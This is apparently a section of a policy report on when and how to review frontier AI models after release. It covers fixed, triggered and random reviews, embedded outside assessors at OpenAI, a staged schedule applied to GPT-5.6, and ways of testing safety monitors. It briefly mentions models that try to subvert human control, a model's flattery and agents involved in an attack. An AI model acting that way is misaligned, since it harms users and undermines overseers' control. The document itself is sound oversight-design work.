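The main advantage of a fixed schedule is that nobody has to decide whether a review is due. Charnock and colleagues add that regular reviews let evaluators compare results over time and check whether earlier fixes worked. But a fixed date may come at the wrong time, and the developer can make things look better beforehand.

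Few companies had committed to a review schedule by late 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written policies of twelve developers. Seven scored 10% or less for their commitments on how often to test their models. Only Anthropic got full marks, for setting intervals in both time and computing power. The scores don't measure whether companies kept their commitments, and some companies have since rewritten their policies.

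The right interval depends on how quickly a finding goes out of date. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that findings about models go out of date fastest, because jailbreaks and prompting methods keep changing, and that findings about a company's governance last longest. A yearly check may be enough for an oversight committee but not for a filter. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl found a yearly interval too long for their international safety report, and they explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they published an early update.

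Reviews triggered by an event direct effort to where the risk has changed, but only if someone notices the event. Charnock and colleagues point out that many triggers are visible only to the developer, so outside evaluators depend on the developer to report them. The developer may also miss an event. Stelling and colleagues scored the policies of twelve companies, and nine got 10% or less for their promises to monitor released models for new kinds of risk.

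The release of a model is a popular trigger for a review because nobody can overlook it. But staff are under heavy pressure to launch on time, so they are likely to rush any extra work due before it. A duty that starts at release also leaves out models that a company uses only internally, and may give the impression that a model poses no risk until customers get it. A quarterly deadline, or one about a month after release, avoids the rush. The rush is a strong reason not to squeeze long studies into the launch, but a much weaker reason to skip short checks of the first days' traffic, which cannot be done at any other time.

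Engineers often schedule maintenance by use. *Modeling, Minimizing and Managing the Risk of Fatigue for Mechanical Components* (2016) calculates service intervals for gas turbines from a count of load cycles. An AI developer could similarly review a model each time its total number of conversations grows tenfold. At 10 million conversations a day, the total reaches 10 million on day 1, 100 million on day 10 and a billion on day 100, so reviews would become less frequent over time. But this schedule wouldn't trigger a review when someone publishes a jailbreak.

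Random spot checks make it harder for a company to prepare a flattering picture. Inspectors of nuclear material, drug factories and British food businesses all use them, according to Charnock and colleagues. But random timing lengthens the average wait for a review. If reviews take place exactly every 90 days, the next review comes an average of 45 days after a fault that starts at a random time. If they take place at completely random times, but equally often overall, the average wait is 90 days, and for 14% of faults it is more than 180. Picking one random day in each 90-day period is a good compromise, with an average wait of about 53 days and a maximum of 180. Spot checks are most useful for practices that a company can improve for a visitor, such as how quickly its staff read alerts, and add little to tests of a model that stays the same.

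### Evaluators who stay

Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous, embedded assessment to reviews on any set schedule. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. The United States already stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. A permanent team doesn't have to negotiate access before each review, and it can start investigating an incident immediately and check later whether the fixes still work. But it takes more staff, and its members may become too friendly with the people they assess. Their paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter, and treats periodic reviews with triggers as a stopgap until continuous assessment is feasible.

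OpenAI took a step in this direction on 16 November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. That is about 100 person-weeks, nearly four times what METR had for its study of AI research at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot.

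The access is narrower than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards for such work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

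OpenAI also keeps some control over what the public will learn. It can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to an explanation from Apollo that Mowshowitz quotes. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is reasonable for a jailbreak, but less so for correcting a misleading safety claim.

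These pilots have end dates, so they are not yet a standing arrangement. They focus on models during training and internal use, so they will reveal little about what customers do with a released model. More outside scrutiny may follow. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that six companies signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that companies have now agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

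Even a permanent team needs set dates for its reviews, because some evidence takes a year to appear and a team without deadlines can keep collecting evidence without reaching a conclusion. The best arrangement is probably an embedded team that works all year and has to answer specific questions by specific dates.

### A staged schedule

The schedule below sets those questions and dates. Day 0 is the day a model becomes available to the public.

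| Stage | Question | Data | Reviewer | Possible decisions | Stop when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Does the live version behave as it did in tests? | Failure rates in real traffic, complaints, repeats of the most important attacks | The developer's incident team, with outside testers for the attacks | Roll back, patch, slow the launch | Reviewers have compared failure rates with the forecast, and no severe fault remains open |
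| Two weeks | What are users reporting that the tests did not predict? | Complaints sorted by product and server, new jailbreaks, warnings from other teams | Staff who did not build or launch the model | Patch, change a default setting, tighten or loosen a filter | Each group of complaints has an explanation, or an owner and a deadline |
| 90 days | What can the model do with better methods, and what did monitoring miss? | Tests on the saved release version, new searches of old logs, known misuse | Outside evaluators with internal access | Change a risk rating, restrict the model, warn victims | Two new methods in a row add no clear gain, and the log search is complete |
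| Six months | Is the original safety argument still correct? | The model report, changes in use, the results of earlier reviews | Outside reviewers who report to the board | Keep, restrict or retire the model | Reviewers have marked every major claim as supported, wrong or untested, and the board has answered |
| Every year, for the family | How have the models affected people and society? | User panels, staggered access, data on health, crime and jobs | Independent researchers and statistical agencies | Change the product, the next model or this schedule | Few people use the family and no important study is still running |

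The first stage needs someone on duty who can withdraw the model, or suspend a feature such as X's image editing, that same night.

Complaints are more useful by the second week if reviewers can separate them by server and product. Doing so would have exposed Anthropic's routing bug. Reviewers should also ask other teams what they have noticed.

Ninety days gives outsiders time to build new tools and the developer time to improve its monitoring. The stopping rule also needs a budget. If the money runs out while new methods are still raising the model's score, the reviewers should report that the search was incomplete.

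At the six-month stage, reviewers check assumptions that may go untested at the other stages. For example, in a six-month review of Claude Opus 4 in November 2025, reviewers could have compared the claimed coverage of Anthropic's biological weapons filters with the logs. They could then have found the gap in coverage four or five months before it ended in April 2026.

Some events should start a review immediately, whatever the date:

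- If someone publishes a new class of jailbreak, the developer retests its safeguards within days.
- If a new tool or method clearly raises a model's score, evaluators repeat the capability tests that the result calls into question.
- If the developer substantially changes the weights, instructions or tools, it repeats the first two stages.
- If there is a serious incident or a near miss, investigators also look for similar cases.
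- If the developer improves its monitoring, it searches the old logs again.
- If use grows tenfold or reaches a new group, such as schoolchildren, the developer checks whether that group has had enough exposure to reveal rare failures.

An event that triggers an early review doesn't cancel the next scheduled one. The developer should assign someone outside the product team to check for these events every week, to reduce the risk of missing one. Evaluators and customers should also be able to request a review and get a written answer.

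A review's findings can also change the date of the next one. *A dependent complex degrading system with non-periodic inspection times* (2024) models a machine whose next inspection comes after 3,000 hours if inspectors find no damage, and after as little as 1,000 if they find a lot. An AI developer that finds an unexplained fault at two weeks could likewise hold the next review at 30 days. *Coating Breakdown Prediction for Ships and Inspection Planning* (2026) finds that an uneven schedule costs less than fixed intervals. Its best schedule has fewer inspections early in a ship's life, because coatings wear out with age. Ordinary faults in AI models often appear soon after a launch or an update, so the same reasoning supports more reviews at the start.

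### GPT-5.6 under this schedule

GPT-5.6 is a useful test because it had both a preview and a dated public launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the limited preview began on 26 June at the US government's request. METR (2026) published an outside evaluation the same day. It had tested the final model and a version without safeguards, but warned that the measurement depended heavily on METR's methods. Public access began on 9 July.

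| Stage | Date | What it could have caught | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | 12 July | A patch that failed on the live version | The Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had not yet noticed |
| Two weeks | 23 July | GPT-5.6 Sol's part in that attack | The wallet payment of 26 June |
| 90 days | 7 October | The wallet payment, better elicitation and the model's success in finding a serious software flaw | Slow effects on users and jobs |
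| Six months | 9 January 2027 | Too early to say | Too early to say |
| Yearly, for the GPT-5 family | August 2026 | Signs of distress that OpenAI had measured in 2025 | The share of any wider effect that was due to GPT-5.6 |

The first stage would have been most useful for checking OpenAI's fixes for the jailbreaks that the UK AI Security Institute had reported.

The two-week review would have come two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Since some of the agents ran on Sol, reviewers could have asked whether Sol behaved similarly for customers who gave it internet access. They would not have discovered the attack, because OpenAI's own alert came first.

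A review triggered by improved monitoring might have exposed the wallet payment before the 90-day review. If the search that found the Medicare breach by 12 August had also covered the test that produced the payment, OpenAI could have learned of the payment in August instead of September.

Evidence about the model's abilities also grew after release. By the end of August, OpenAI had described how two settings, one of which let the model keep its earlier reasoning, improved GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test. On 21 October, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* disclosed that the security company Calif had used Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. OpenAI had been coordinating the response for two months, so reviewers with internal access could have known about the flaw on 7 October, two weeks before the public.

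That discovery might not have changed the model's risk rating, because OpenAI had treated the whole GPT-5.6 family as having high cyber capability since launch. Reviewers could still have used the case to decide who should get access to the model for defensive work, and how much help software maintainers would need.

By then Sol was no longer OpenAI's newest model. According to Enterprise DNA, GPT-6 Astra had launched on 3 September, 56 days after GPT-5.6 became public. Under a fixed 90-day rule, the main findings would therefore have arrived 34 days after Astra's launch, too late to influence it.

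### Adapting the schedule

When a successor is released, reviewers should do a short closing review of the old model. They list its unresolved faults, check whether the new model shares them, and save the old version for later tests. The full 90-day review can then cover both models, with separate results for each. The developer should keep testing the old model's safeguards while it is available and could still help an attacker. If a new release ended all review of the old model, a developer could avoid every long review by releasing a new model each quarter.

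In a limited preview, dates are a poor guide to when to review a model because so few people use it. Suppose forty partners have a total of 20,000 conversations a day. Over 13 days, the length of GPT-5.6's preview, that makes 260,000 conversations. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 87,000 on the failure rate. A public service with 10 million conversations a day reaches the same total in 37 minutes. The preview should therefore end with its own review to decide whether to widen access, and the 72-hour and two-week stages should restart at public release. Capability tests need not wait for heavy use, because skilled partners can still find dangerous abilities quickly.

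Developers of open-weight models should complete the first three stages before they publish the weights. They can offer the model through their own servers for 90 days and fix the problems found in the reviews. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 shows that a developer can test a model with partners and API customers first. Waiting delays researchers and small companies that need the weights, so a developer could shorten the wait for a model that is clearly weaker than others already available to download. Evaluators should test fine-tuned versions 90 days and six months after the weights are published, to warn defenders and inform the next release.

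When a developer releases frequent small updates, restarting the whole schedule each time would postpone the longer reviews indefinitely, but ignoring the updates could let through a fault like GPT-4o's flattery. Each update should therefore get its own short checks, while the dates of the longer reviews stay fixed. The developer should also compare every version with the one from the last full review, because small changes can add up. If each update may lower the refusal rate by up to one percentage point without further testing, twelve updates could lower it by 12 points.

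Models that are never released to the public also need a review schedule. METR dates Anthropic's internal models from the day most employees could use them, which is a sensible day 0 for these reviews. At the 72-hour and two-week stages, reviewers would then examine staff use and agents' logs, and give less weight to customer complaints.

### Objections to the schedule

The most practical objection is that there aren't enough evaluators. Suppose each of the three longer reviews takes 27 person-weeks for one kind of risk, as METR's study of Anthropic did. Suppose also that a developer releases a major model every 110 days, the interval Gomez and colleagues cite for the industry. The reviews would take about 206 person-weeks a year, or four to five people working full-time. Covering four kinds of risk at ten companies would require about 180 specialists. Companies of this size can afford the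 salaries, but there may not yet be that many specialists.

Reviews also take time from the staff who answer reviewers' questions. Gomez and colleagues warn of "assurance fatigue" when audits are too frequent, and note that even a rapid audit typically takes six to eight weeks. Reviewers can save effort by reusing results that are still valid and by dropping the separate six-month review for models that few people still use. Dropping every six-month review would reduce the number of specialists needed to about 100. Reviewers should then prioritize the models with the most dangerous abilities and the most users.

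A clean review can also give false reassurance. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault of the kind whose evidence takes 60 days to arrive on average. A clean review on day 7, which would see such a fault only 11% of the time, lowers the chance to

0.2 × 0.89 / (0.2 × 0.89 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

A clean review on day 90 lowers the probability of a slow fault to about 5%. The first review provides almost no evidence about slow faults, so a company should not advertise its result as proof of safety. Every report should list the problems that the review could not have found by that date. Transluce plans to disclose which access requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and other reviewers should do the same.

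A more serious worry is that companies will release a model too early because they have promised to review it later. The schedule could make this worse if developers base their safety arguments on the 90-day review catching whatever the tests missed. A developer should rely on a later review only for harms that it can detect early and reverse, such as an annoying default setting. That rules out cases where the model helps someone make a biological weapon, and anything that people can do with downloaded weights. For those risks, the developer has to be satisfied before release that the model is safe enough, and the later reviews only check whether that judgment was right.

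Reviews can also duplicate continuous monitoring, as the FDA's abandoned 18-month drug reviews did. Reviewers should accept the monitor's results and spend their time testing whether it works. They can insert 50 harmless test cases into the records and count how many it flags. If it flags 40, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is roughly 67% to 89%, and reviewers can examine the ten it missed. If reviewers find nothing new at a stage for several models in a row, the company should shorten that stage or merge it with another.

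Testing for jailbreaks and dangerous abilities often does more good before release than after, since outside testers may get only a few days with a model before it comes out. A developer with one spare week of expert time should probably use it then. But even with more time before release, testers can't see how millions of people will use a model, and work that delays a launch is the most likely to be rushed. Evaluators can use the months after release to build better tests without delaying anyone, then run those tests on the next model before it comes out.
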